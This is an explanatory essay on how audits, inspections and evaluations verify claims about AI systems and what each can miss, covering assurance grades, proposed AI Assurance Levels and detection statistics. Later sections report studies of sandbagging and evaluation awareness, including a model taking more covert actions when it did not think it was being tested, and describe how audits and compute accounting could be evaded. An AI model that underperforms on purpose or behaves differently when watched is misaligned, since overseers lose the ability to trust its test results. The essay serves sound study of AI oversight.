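# What site visits, audits and inspections of AI systems can establish, and what each can miss

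## What a visit, an audit or an inspection can prove

Access-dependent verification means checking a claim by methods that need the consent or cooperation of the audited party, the company or state that made the claim. It usually takes the form of site visits, audits and inspections. These matter for artificial intelligence because the leading companies keep private most of what an outsider would want to examine, including the models, the training records and the results of internal tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reported that developers were doing most evaluations of their proprietary systems themselves and choosing which methods and results to publish.

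A developer might claim that no model in use can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. A visitor to the office who watches the company's best-known model fail at that task has some evidence for this claim, but much less than is needed to establish it.

For one thing, developers rarely run just one model, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of whole companies. They keep several checkpoints (saved versions of a model), research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted to particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. To believe the claim, the visitor would need a list of all these, some reason to think it is complete, and a result for each from a test hard enough to bring the capability out. The visitor would also want evidence that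 the tested models are the ones running in the data centres. Somebody also has to decide what "in use" covers, since a model that only the company's own researchers work with can still do harm.

Nearly all of this material has to come from the developer, which is the awkward thing about the whole arrangement.

### Outside, inside and on the chip

Some ways of checking rely less on the audited party. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorted ten methods by whose agreement each requires. They considered two violations of treaties between states, training a model without authorisation and running an unauthorised data centre, and assumed an adversary trying to hide both.

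Their first category, national technical means, is an arms-control term for methods a state can use without the suspect's permission. These include satellite and infrared imaging, estimates of power consumption, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblower reports. Access-dependent methods require the suspected state to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or AI developers' premises. Hardware-dependent methods require an agreement that binds chip makers to build location tracking or automatic reporting of forbidden uses into their chips. The same division applies to a single company, with the company's consent taking the place of the state's.

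Observation from outside does little on its own to verify the claim about capability levels. A big data centre gives off heat and draws power, and an analyst can use the power draw to estimate roughly how much computation goes on there. But models above and below the threshold may run on the same racks, and Wasil and colleagues concede that national technical means are weak against software-level violations. Checks built into chips might one day help detect such violations, but in 2024 they needed more research, and the advanced chips already in circulation lacked them.

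The categories also depend on each other, since a visit is partly a way to collect evidence that something else has to produce. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors in a data centre read activity logs kept by the chips. They think an inspection would probably need some hardware rule of that kind to reveal an unauthorised training run.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is how much confidence in a claim the evidence behind a finding justifies. The vocabulary for grading it comes from accounting, particularly from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard applies to engagements other than audits and reviews of historical financial information, such as checking a company's statement that it complies with a law, which is fairly similar to checking a statement about AI models.

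Auditors can give two grades of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they noticed anything that suggests a material misstatement. In the running example, a reasonable assurance report would read roughly "no model above the level was in use on 1 October", and a limited assurance report "in the work we did, we found nothing to suggest that a model above the level was in use on 1 October".

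An auditor who had looked at very little could truthfully sign the second sentence. This is presumably why the IAASB requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work behind it and to warn that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide for people who check sustainability reports, treats the difference between the two as mainly a matter of how much confidence the reader gains.

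In the board's view, the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified. Limited assurance can range from just above the point at which it raises readers' confidence by a clearly more than inconsequential amount to just short of reasonable assurance, so two reports with the same label may deserve quite different amounts of belief. Reasonable assurance is still not certainty, because auditors test selectively, rely on internal controls that have limits, and work with evidence that is more often persuasive than conclusive. Materiality, the point at which a misstatement could reasonably influence the decisions of people relying on the report, is the same for both grades. An auditor giving limited assurance looks for misstatements of the same size but is less likely to find them.

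For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues have proposed a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels, with limited assurance at the bottom.

### Error and deception

The developer's claim could be false because somebody forgot a model or hid one. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which takes effect for financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, distinguishes the two by intent. An error is an unintended misstatement, while deception is intended and counts as fraud under the standard when its purpose is to gain an unjust or illegal advantage.

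The IAASB says auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, and more likely still to miss fraud by management, because managers are often in a position to manipulate records, present false information or override the controls on other employees. It adds that procedures that are effective at finding errors may not be effective at finding fraud.

An accidental omission usually doesn't affect the other records. If an engineer forgets to list a model, the log of computing time still includes it, and an auditor who compares the list with the log will find the mismatch. Someone who leaves the model out on purpose has a motive to make the two agree. A match is therefore good evidence that no model was left out through carelessness, but rather poor evidence that a determined management has hidden none. In an AI audit, the people with the strongest motive to mislead may well be the ones who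 decide what the auditor sees.

### How far into the model

Auditors can test a model with different levels of access. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or some of its activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input). White-box access gives auditors full access to the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), activations and gradients (which measure how small changes inside the model would alter its output), and lets them fine-tune the model (train it further).

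Casper and colleagues add a category they call outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. An auditor could have all of a model's weights and none of this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates access to the model, information about it, and time. In practice, the time allowed ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. An auditor with the weights and three days may well find less than one with shallower access and two months.

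People disagree about the value of black-box access, the shallowest kind. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, and treats the results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues think black-box results can mislead, because they depend on which inputs the evaluators thought of, and because a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

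A model's output can settle whether the model did a certain thing, but only for the system that was tested and the inputs that were tried. A developer's claim about what its models cannot do depends almost entirely on inputs that nobody tried. Deeper access helps test such a claim because fine-tuning can bring out a dormant capability that ordinary questions do not reveal.

### Five questions for any finding

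If an auditor reports after a visit that no model is above the level, the report might still be wrong, or true but irrelevant, in several ways.

*Is this the system that the company uses?* Even with identical weights, a system's behaviour depends on its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can operate, and the rules that send some requests to a different model. Relaxing even one filter can change the risk. An auditor who tests a copy in a special environment therefore needs separate evidence that customers and employees get the same system.

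Auditors also need to know whether they have been given everything. An auditor can find every document in a set accurate and never learn that others were left out. The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements and has a standard remedy, the written representation, which is a formal statement by the audited party on which the auditor relies. Here the audited party declares that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The auditor must weigh that statement against the other evidence but usually has no direct way to check it. The statement helps catch accidental omissions because it makes someone go and look, but it offers little protection against deception, since the people who left documents out would also sign it. Brundage and colleagues put more hope in compute accounting, which means tracking how a company used its computing power, so that auditors can confirm the declared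 work and find any undeclared work. They also call it technically challenging, and expect that less intensive audits will have to take claims about computing power on trust.

*Are the records genuine?* A complete set of files can still contain altered ones. In ordinary assurance work, the auditor may accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to believe otherwise or the engagement is itself about their authenticity. The fraud standard also requires the auditor to investigate signs that a document is not authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without saying so. This approach is sensible for a business with many routine papers, but it depends on the auditor noticing something odd, and a competent forgery gives the auditor very little to notice.

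A test records how a model performs on certain tasks, with a certain amount of effort by the testers, so it may not establish a claim about what the model is capable of. Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access makes evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous capability, an error they call a false negative. They also worry that hurried evaluators may overstate what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to investigate sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test.

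A finding that something is "in use" describes the present, so it can stop being true after the audit, whereas annual accounts describe a year that has ended. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor considers events up to the date of the report and must respond to later facts that would have changed it, but has no duty to look for them. Brundage and colleagues think that parts of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and lapse when one of them fails.

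### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

An inspector can show that a company runs a model above the level with one model and one successful test. Showing that the company runs no such model requires finding every model and giving each a test that would have succeeded if the capability had been there. The inspector can never quite finish finding the models or testing them. The list of models may be incomplete, and even one model has so many possible inputs that, as Casper and colleagues note, nobody can form a complete picture by trying them.

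How much a clean result proves depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the check finds a violation of a given size if there is one. If a company declares 40 systems, 2 of them break the rules, and inspectors pick 10 at random, they miss both violations when both are among the 30 systems they did not pick. The chance of that is 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56%, so the detection probability is about 44%. In general, with N declared systems, K of which break the rules, and n inspections, the chance of missing every violation is C(N − K, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

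Suppose that before the visit there was a 20% chance that the company had two such systems and an 80% chance that it had none. Of 1,000 companies in that position, about 200 would be in violation, and about 112 of those would pass the inspection. All 800 companies with no such systems would pass too. Of the 912 companies with a clean result, 112 would therefore be in violation, or about 12%. Inspecting a quarter of the systems and finding nothing wrong thus lowers the probability of a violation from 20% to about 12%.

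More inspections help, provided that the offending systems are on the list:

| Systems inspected, of 40 | Chance of missing both offenders | Chance of a violation after a clean result, if offenders are on the list | The same, if offenders were never declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 12% | 20% |
| 20 | 24% | 6% | 20% |
| 27 | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| 31 | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The last column never changes. If a violator keeps the offending systems off the list, its 40 declared systems are as clean as an honest company's. Inspections of them are certain to come out clean in both cases, so the results are not evidence of compliance. In a mixed case, the 20% is split evenly between a 10% chance that the offenders are on the list and a 10% chance that they are not. Ten clean inspections then lower the total to about 16%, and forty lower it to 11%. Repeat inspections of the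 listed systems do not lower it further.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. They assume that inspectors choose systems at random and that the company cannot foresee the choice. If the company can steer inspectors towards safe systems, the probability of detection may fall to zero. (The IAASB cautions auditors about a milder version of this problem, in which discussing detailed procedures with the audited party makes those procedures too predictable.) The figures also assume that inspectors always recognise an offending system when they examine one. If they recognise only 70% of the offending systems they examine, the chance of missing both rises from 56% to 68%, and ten clean inspections leave the suspicion at 14.5% rather than 12%.

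The 20% is an assumption, and a reader who started at 5% or 60% would reach a different estimate. Whatever the starting point, inspections of declared systems give no evidence about whether undeclared ones exist, unless the visit turns up something that points to a system that was not declared. Otherwise, that evidence has to come from power and purchase records, an insider, or access to places the company did not offer. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty with undeclared sites.

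## The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade audits by how much deception and how many "abstraction errors" could still lie behind a favourable finding. A reader makes an abstraction error by, for example, treating an audit of one system as a verdict on the whole company. This can happen even when everything in the report is true and nobody at the company has hidden anything. An AAL-1 audit examines one system over a few weeks. AAL-4 would require continuous verification of an entire company, on the assumption that it is trying to cheat, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible in January 2026.

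### Abstraction errors

*Portfolio blindness* means judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. An auditor might spend three weeks on a public chatbot and conclude, correctly, that it won't help anyone break into a network. That finding isn't evidence about the internal coding agent the company's engineers may be using, which runs on a newer checkpoint, has permission to change the company's own software, and has no filter on their requests.

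*Configuration drift* can make a finding about a single model out of date. Suppose an auditor tests a product in March with a strict filter and no web access. In April the product team loosens the filter, which was blocking ordinary questions, and gives some users a browsing tool. The company can still truthfully tell customers that an auditor tested this model, because the weights haven't changed, but the finding may not apply to the product they now use. The same problem occurs if the auditor tested a special copy that never matched the public product.

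Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, which the paper calls *non-compositional safety*. A model may refuse to plan an intrusion when asked in a single conversation. Inside a scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and carry on a task over many steps), the same model may complete most of the task because each step looks harmless by itself. Testing only the bare model can also make a company look worse than it is, since a model with a worrying ability may pose little risk behind strong controls.

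A *boundary mismatch* occurs when a company guards its public product well but its internal systems badly. It may check its customers' identities, limit their requests and watch for abuse, while keeping the model's weights on storage that hundreds of employees can read. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without any of the public protections. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading developers have lost research-related intellectual property to theft.

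Examining the same model more closely does not reduce any of these errors. Reducing them requires examining more than the model, so the higher levels broaden the audit as well as deepen it. Under the proposal, a lead auditor would combine evidence about the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and governance, including who wrote the documents and what incentives they had.

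### AAL-1: a few weeks with one system

At AAL-1, auditors get black-box access to several versions of a system through its API, the interface that lets programs send it requests. They can read its chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and turn off its safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous inputs and outputs. They also receive an overview of the safeguards, an organisation chart, a list of key staff, a limited set of documents about the system, and written representations, including attestations about how the company trained the model.

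The auditors run their own private tests for dangerous capabilities, do limited red-teaming (attacking a system to find out how it fails), read the documents, and ask key staff who reports to whom. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing through the API, they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit of this kind can detect dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, such as writing working exploit code. It can also reveal glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation, and basic failures in its safeguards. It can't detect capabilities that take sophisticated effort to bring out, differences between the documents and what people do, undisclosed systems or training runs, or intentional concealment. The auditors largely take the company's statements at face value.

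The paper acknowledges that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit, but argues that it provides better evidence than self-assessment alone. It counts among the first examples METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and three of the paper's authors work there, so this is partly METR's classification of its own work.

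### AAL-2: months of direct evidence

An AAL-2 audit takes months at least and covers one or more systems as well as the company's wider practices. Auditors have gray-box access to the key systems, can remove the safeguards, and see samples of logs and records of how the company allocated its computing power. They read safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough), records of decisions and reports of past incidents. They also have access to whistleblowing channels and interview staff in safety, security, policy and engineering.

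AAL-2 differs from AAL-1 mainly in the evidence behind the auditor's conclusion. Suppose the company states that it tested a model for cyber capabilities before release and that the scores were under its limit. At AAL-1, the auditor reads that statement and may ask someone about it. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the tests, looks up the release checklist, and finds out whether the people who approved the release had seen the scores before they did so. The paper's example of an AAL-2 conclusion is that the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure for this deployment.

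Brundage and colleagues expect these audits to reveal negligence, cherry-picked test results, basic failures of security controls, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined. The audits would still miss problems in systems or processes that nobody sampled, as well as long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs, "shadow" systems and sophisticated fraud. The auditors assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Because of the second assumption, the audits can't establish that the company is honest.

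Interviews also depend on what the staff know. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that auditors applying *ISO/IEC 42001*, a certifiable standard for managing AI, check that management processes exist, but the standard doesn't address whether the staff understand the systems. An AAL-2 auditor does at least talk to the engineers. But if AI systems did much of the research behind a safeguard, a truthful engineer might give a confident but wrong account of why it works, and an interview would be a poor way to catch the error.

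The level also requires accredited auditors who don't depend on a single client. In other fields, the usual limit is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees from one client. An auditor with five equally large clients gets 20% of its fees from each. It would need seven such clients to get under 15%, or eleven to get under 10%. There may not be that many leading AI developers, so the paper suggests that AI auditors might need a higher limit, or clients other than those developers.

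### AAL-3: standing access to everything

At AAL-3 the lead auditor stays for years and brings in specialist subcontractors. The auditors have white-box access to all models, may examine any system, process or decision, and can read internal communications about safety and security as they arrive. Software monitors for changes in the models' behaviour and for undeclared training. The auditors follow major decisions on training, deployment and exceptions to safety rules as the company makes them. An outside oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit.

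According to the paper, this would catch most concealment and corner-cutting, material misrepresentations, and major undisclosed training runs, "given adequate compute accounting". It would miss extremely sophisticated deception in which someone has compromised the monitoring equipment or several parties collude. The auditors still assume that the monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

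The example conclusion for this level is that the auditors can see all major training runs and deployments, and that the compute accounts show no undisclosed run above an agreed threshold. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and its auditors can account for 97% of their use over 30 days. The remaining 3% is 90,000 chip-days, equivalent to 3,000 chips running for the whole month. That may be too little to train a leading model from scratch, but further training of an existing model can take far less. The accounts can therefore establish a maximum size for a hidden run but can't rule one out, and they cover only the chips that the auditors know about.

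Some changes use hardly any computing power. Brundage and colleagues mention disabling a safety feature and carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. A ledger of chip-hours would show neither, so they also want protected channels and rewards for employees who report omissions.

### AAL-4: assuming that the company cheats

AAL-4 is for readers who won't accept any assumption of good faith. One intended use is an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards. The paper reports finding no definition of "very high assurance" in the auditing literature, so it borrows from work on verifying arms control.

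Several audit teams, selected independently of each other, would have full access to the organisation. They would inspect buildings without notice, examine training data, weights and deployment settings, and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. Tamper-evident logs would cover the company's infrastructure. Hardware attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from a chip of its identity and the software it runs, would support the records. Other specialists would attack the verification system to find weaknesses. According to the paper, governments would probably have to take part, to lend legitimacy, enforce the findings and handle national security information.

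An AAL-4 auditor might conclude that attestation and cryptographic logs confirm compliance with a cap on computing power, even after allowing for attempts at evasion. The paper says an AAL-4 audit can detect hidden training runs, shadow systems and selective disclosure to the extent that the verification infrastructure can detect them, which is rather circular. It says the audit would miss wholly new evasion techniques, hardware compromised in the supply chain, and unknown flaws in the cryptographic tools.

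Brundage and colleagues write in their summary that auditors at this level can rule out materially significant deception, but their later statement that no verification regime provides absolute guarantees is more accurate. A chip's attestation is only as reliable as the chip itself, and someone who altered the chip before delivery might have made it misreport which software it is running.

### Access without leaks

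Each higher level exposes more information that a company has good reason to protect. The information that would convince a sceptical outsider is often what a rival or a foreign government would most like to steal. This problem is known in the arms-control literature as the transparency-security trade-off.

Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to protect confidential material during an audit, mostly from other industries. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Companies preparing a merger use "clean teams", whose members may see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An audit can also split the sensitive material among several auditors, but this weakens assurance. If one auditor sees the training logs and another sees the list of models, neither can spot a mismatch between them, and the lead auditor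 has to combine their findings without seeing all the material.

Secure test environments should prevent auditors from stealing the model and the company from watching the tests. OpenMined, which makes the privacy software PySyft, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on secure areas of Nvidia H100 chips. When the paper was written, the trials had covered only small systems that were not in production.

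Under the proposal, auditors would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. This helps only when the auditor knows what to ask for, because a company doesn't have to refuse access that nobody has requested.

### Costs and dates

The paper gives only rough cost figures, "with very high uncertainty". Its forecasts for the two higher levels depend on investment that it also calls for.

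| Level | Estimated cost | When feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more per engagement | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting intellectual property and standardising methods |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 if significant investment began soon |
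| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

The single figure for AAL-3 and AAL-4 is hard to believe, because AAL-4 adds teams, unannounced inspections and the destruction of hardware, which would probably raise the figure.

The figure for AAL-2, $1 million or more, also looks low. For a rough comparison, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the think tank that Brundage co-founded to promote these audits, wanted $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, $1 million pays for slightly more than four people for six months. They would have to examine several systems, the security arrangements and the decision-making of a company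 that may have thousands of employees, so the audit would probably cost more than $1 million.

Mid-2026 has passed, so the AAL-2 forecast can be checked. There has been some progress on protecting both sides' secrets. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) described a pilot of secure access for auditors in August, and quoted three Google DeepMind researchers as writing that Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts stops a developer from preparing a model for the test, which is useful at any level, but it doesn't provide the logs, decision records and interviews that an AAL-2 auditor also needs.

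The forecast also depended on institutions that did not exist. AAL-2 calls for accredited auditors, and an oversight body would read AAL-3 reports, but in January 2026 both the accreditation programme and the oversight body were only recommendations in the paper. Demand for audits may be growing faster than the supply of auditors. MINT Lab described auditor access as becoming a legal obligation and noted that AVERI had endorsed the bill that became Illinois's SB 315. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as a think tank trying to work out how to make such audits effective and universal. He told Fortune that existing accounting and testing firms, or new start-ups, could do the auditing. It is unclear whether anyone has completed a full AAL-2 audit.

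The forecasts for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are hard to prove wrong. If nobody can do an AAL-3 audit by early 2027, defenders of the forecast can say that the investment never came.

### How much the levels tell a reader

The lists of what each level can and can't detect are the authors' judgements. Nobody had measured a detection probability for any level, and no AAL-3 or AAL-4 audits existed to measure. This matters to anyone deciding whether to buy from a company or sign a treaty with it, because the wording covers a wide range. An AAL-3 audit is supposed to detect "most" concealment. Suppose there was a 20% chance before the audit that a company was concealing something. If "most" means 55%, a clean result lowers that chance to about 10%. If it means 95%, the chance falls to about 1%.

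Brundage and colleagues propose research that would help. They want to know whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and they suggest having a second team repeat an audit with equivalent access. But two competent teams given the same incomplete evidence will probably agree with each other, and both may be wrong, so agreement doesn't show that an audit can detect problems. Brundage and colleagues also propose that independent teams try to fool the verification systems, for example by creating shadow systems, which comes closer to the test of detection a reader needs.

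An exercise of that kind could measure how often auditors find undeclared training jobs. If a company secretly set up 20 such jobs and the auditors found 13, the detection rate would be 65%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The result might also overstate how well auditors would do in a real case, since staff who plant a job for an exercise have less reason to hide it well than a manager who stands to lose a product launch.

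A second difficulty is that each level combines duration, access, independence and method in a fixed way, but real audits combine them differently. One auditor might have full access to the weights for ten days, while another might stay for a year and have no financial ties to the company, but only have API access. Access is cumulative from one level to the next, which suggests that an audit should take the level of its weakest part. Both audits would then probably be AAL-1, the same as three weeks of ordinary testing, and the label wouldn't show what made each of them useful. Grading the four things separately would make a report clumsier but more informative.

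The scale also mixes how much the auditor looked at with how sure the auditor is. AAL-1 covers one system, and AAL-3 covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues think it is inherently difficult, perhaps impossible, to be highly confident about a company's overall risk from one system alone, because something relevant may lie elsewhere. That seems right for claims about a company, but some claims are narrow, such as the claim that a particular set of weights was not trained on a particular dataset. An auditor might establish a claim like that very firmly without a multi-year stay. Under ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, the subject of the report and the grade of assurance are separate choices.

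The example conclusions have a related weakness because their subject changes between levels. The example for AAL-1 is about what a model can do, the one for AAL-2 is about whether the company followed a procedure, and those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are about how much computing power it used. The conclusions become firmer partly because the subject becomes easier to measure. No example claim appears at all four levels. For the claim that no model can break into a well-defended network, AAL-4 would give much better evidence that the auditors had found every model, but it would do less to show that their tests had revealed everything those models could do.

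The auditors' lists mention only at AAL-1 that some capabilities are hard to bring out, but a model that underperforms on purpose could cause trouble at every level. The paper acknowledges that auditors will eventually have to plan for deception "by human or machine". In January 2026, it put very sophisticated scheming by AI systems at least a few months away. Those months have passed, so deliberate underperformance probably belongs among the things that higher-level audits can miss.

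In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) objects to schemes like this one. He thinks AI auditors keep reinventing what accountants settled long ago, including rules on independence, evidence and grades of opinion. In his view, AI auditing instead needs more criteria, the standards against which an auditor judges a system. Brown's firm, BABL AI, certifies AI auditors and lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000 in European platform audits, so he has a stake in the answer.

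He seems about half right about the grades. AAL-1 and AAL-2 overlap substantially with the existing grades of limited and reasonable assurance, and a second set of terms may well confuse people. But the accountants' scale has no grade for an engagement that assumes active, well-funded cheating from the start. Brundage and colleagues also argue that an investor and a treaty partner need such different things from an audit that a single standard would be too weak for one or too burdensome for the other.

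The two sides agree more than they differ on criteria, since Brundage and colleagues say that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for these systems. This gap affects every level. At AAL-4, auditors could establish with near certainty that a company had followed its own safety policy exactly, but the policy might still be weak.

Even with a sensible criterion, an auditor may not know how much testing is enough. Brown asks how many outputs make a sufficient sample when a system's answers vary from one run to the next. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answer, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. For a service that handles a million similar requests a day, that still allows up to 1,000 harmful answers. Neither the sample nor the assurance level determines whether this is acceptable, because that depends on the harm.

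The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of systems within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. It leaves the choice beyond that open, but says the choice should weigh the cost of an audit against the severity of the risk and the rewards for cutting corners. By that test, the leading developers are poor candidates for AAL-2. The paper describes the two lower levels as suited to checking good-faith compliance on relatively low-impact risks, whereas these developers have the most dangerous models and a great deal to gain from releasing them early. The recommendation makes sense given what auditors could manage in 2026, but until AAL-3 works, auditors at these companies would have to assume that nobody there is actively deceiving them.

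## Testing a model from outside and from inside

An AAL-1 audit is mostly black-box testing. The evaluators don't enter the developer's offices or hold a copy of the model, so the developer reveals comparatively little, but a finding of no problems is hard to interpret.

### An evaluation through an interface

If a developer asks outsiders to test whether a new model can break into a well-defended network, the testers probably won't have long to prepare. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

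The evaluators typically receive login details for a near-final version of the model, some notes about it, and a deadline. They may also get a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Without one, refusals can hide the ability the evaluators are trying to measure.

Next the evaluators choose tasks. One public set, Intercode CTF, puts the model in a sealed-off computing environment with a command line and asks it to find a hidden piece of text. A program can check the answer without human judgment. The evaluators write instructions, connect the model to its tools, and run each task several times because the model's output varies. Then they read transcripts of the failures, because a score of zero doesn't show whether the task was too hard, the model refused, or a tool crashed.

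Finally, the evaluators report the scores and the test conditions. The developer may quote the results in its system card, the document released with a new model, but NPR found that these cards often give little detail about how the evaluators reached their results. Some evaluators publish their full reports themselves. There is no general standard for what a report must include.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' capabilities in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. SecureBio cut down its assessment and then got four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

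### What a clean result supports

If the evaluators run 1,000 independent trials and the model never breaks in, they can be 95% confident that its true success rate per trial is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 unsuccessful trials would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. For n trials without a break-in, the exact upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore about 3% for 100 trials and 0.03% for 10,000.

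The clean result doesn't rule out success by an attacker who is no more persistent than the evaluators were. If the true break-in rate were 0.3%, someone who ran another 1,000 trials would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The trials also have to be independent, and often they aren't. An evaluator who runs 50 tasks 20 times each has 1,000 trials, but if the model either can or can't do a given task, repeating it adds almost no information. The effective number of trials is then 50, and the bound is about 6%. Grading errors loosen the bound too. If the grading program misses three in ten successes, 1,000 trials with no recorded successes give a bound of 0.43%.

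Even a correct bound applies only to the tested version of the model, on tasks drawn from the same pool and with the same tools and instructions. Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative about anything outside the specific settings of the test. Running more trials tightens the bound but doesn't make the test conditions more like real use.

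### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. An incidental result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study of hidden underperformance, gives an idea of how much evaluators can miss when they do this badly. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small public model that was not hiding any ability, on a single worked example from a set of reasoning questions. Its accuracy on that set rose by 10 percentage points. A worked example from a programming test raised its reasoning accuracy by the same amount. This suggests that the training brought out an ability the model already had, since a programming example is unlikely to teach reasoning.

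Evaluators with only an ordinary interface can't train the model like this. They can try different prompts, but Taylor and colleagues found this unreliable. Some apparently irrelevant prompts raised the scores of harmless models, and different models responded to different prompts. An evaluator with four days and a long list of tasks won't have time to try many prompts.

### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

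A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently during the test. Apollo Research, a group that specialises in detecting deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI to measure this effect in OpenAI's o3 model. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers edited the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, when they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

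In the first comparison, the model took covert actions a little over half as often with its suspicions intact as it did without them. Evaluators could correct for awareness by roughly doubling the rate they measured only if the effect were always that size, and it may differ between models and between kinds of behaviour. Doubling also doesn't help if a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, because the rate measured in those tests would be zero.

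Reading a model's written reasoning catches some cases where it is aware of being evaluated. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of its own model, Mythos Preview, which found such awareness in the written reasoning 0.8% of the time. Methods that examine the model's activations found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. If those methods are accurate, someone reading only the reasoning would have missed most cases.

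Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that once models can recognise tests and suppress misbehaviour in them, an absence of observed failures is no longer strong evidence. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe no one is watching. Mallen, by contrast, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal.

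A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most for claims about how it tends to behave. For claims about what it can do, such as breaking into a network, awareness is a problem only if the model also holds back, which is called sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A model might sandbag to serve its own goal. A developer might cause it by accident, for instance by trying to remove dangerous knowledge but only hiding it. Or someone might deliberately train a model to do badly on safety tests. An evaluator who can only query the model sees the same low score in each case, but the developer is dishonest only if it arranged the result or knew of it and kept quiet.

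### Was it the same model?

LMArena is a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two chatbots and choose the one they prefer. In April 2025 its operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered was customised to appeal to human voters. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced their statement on his blog.

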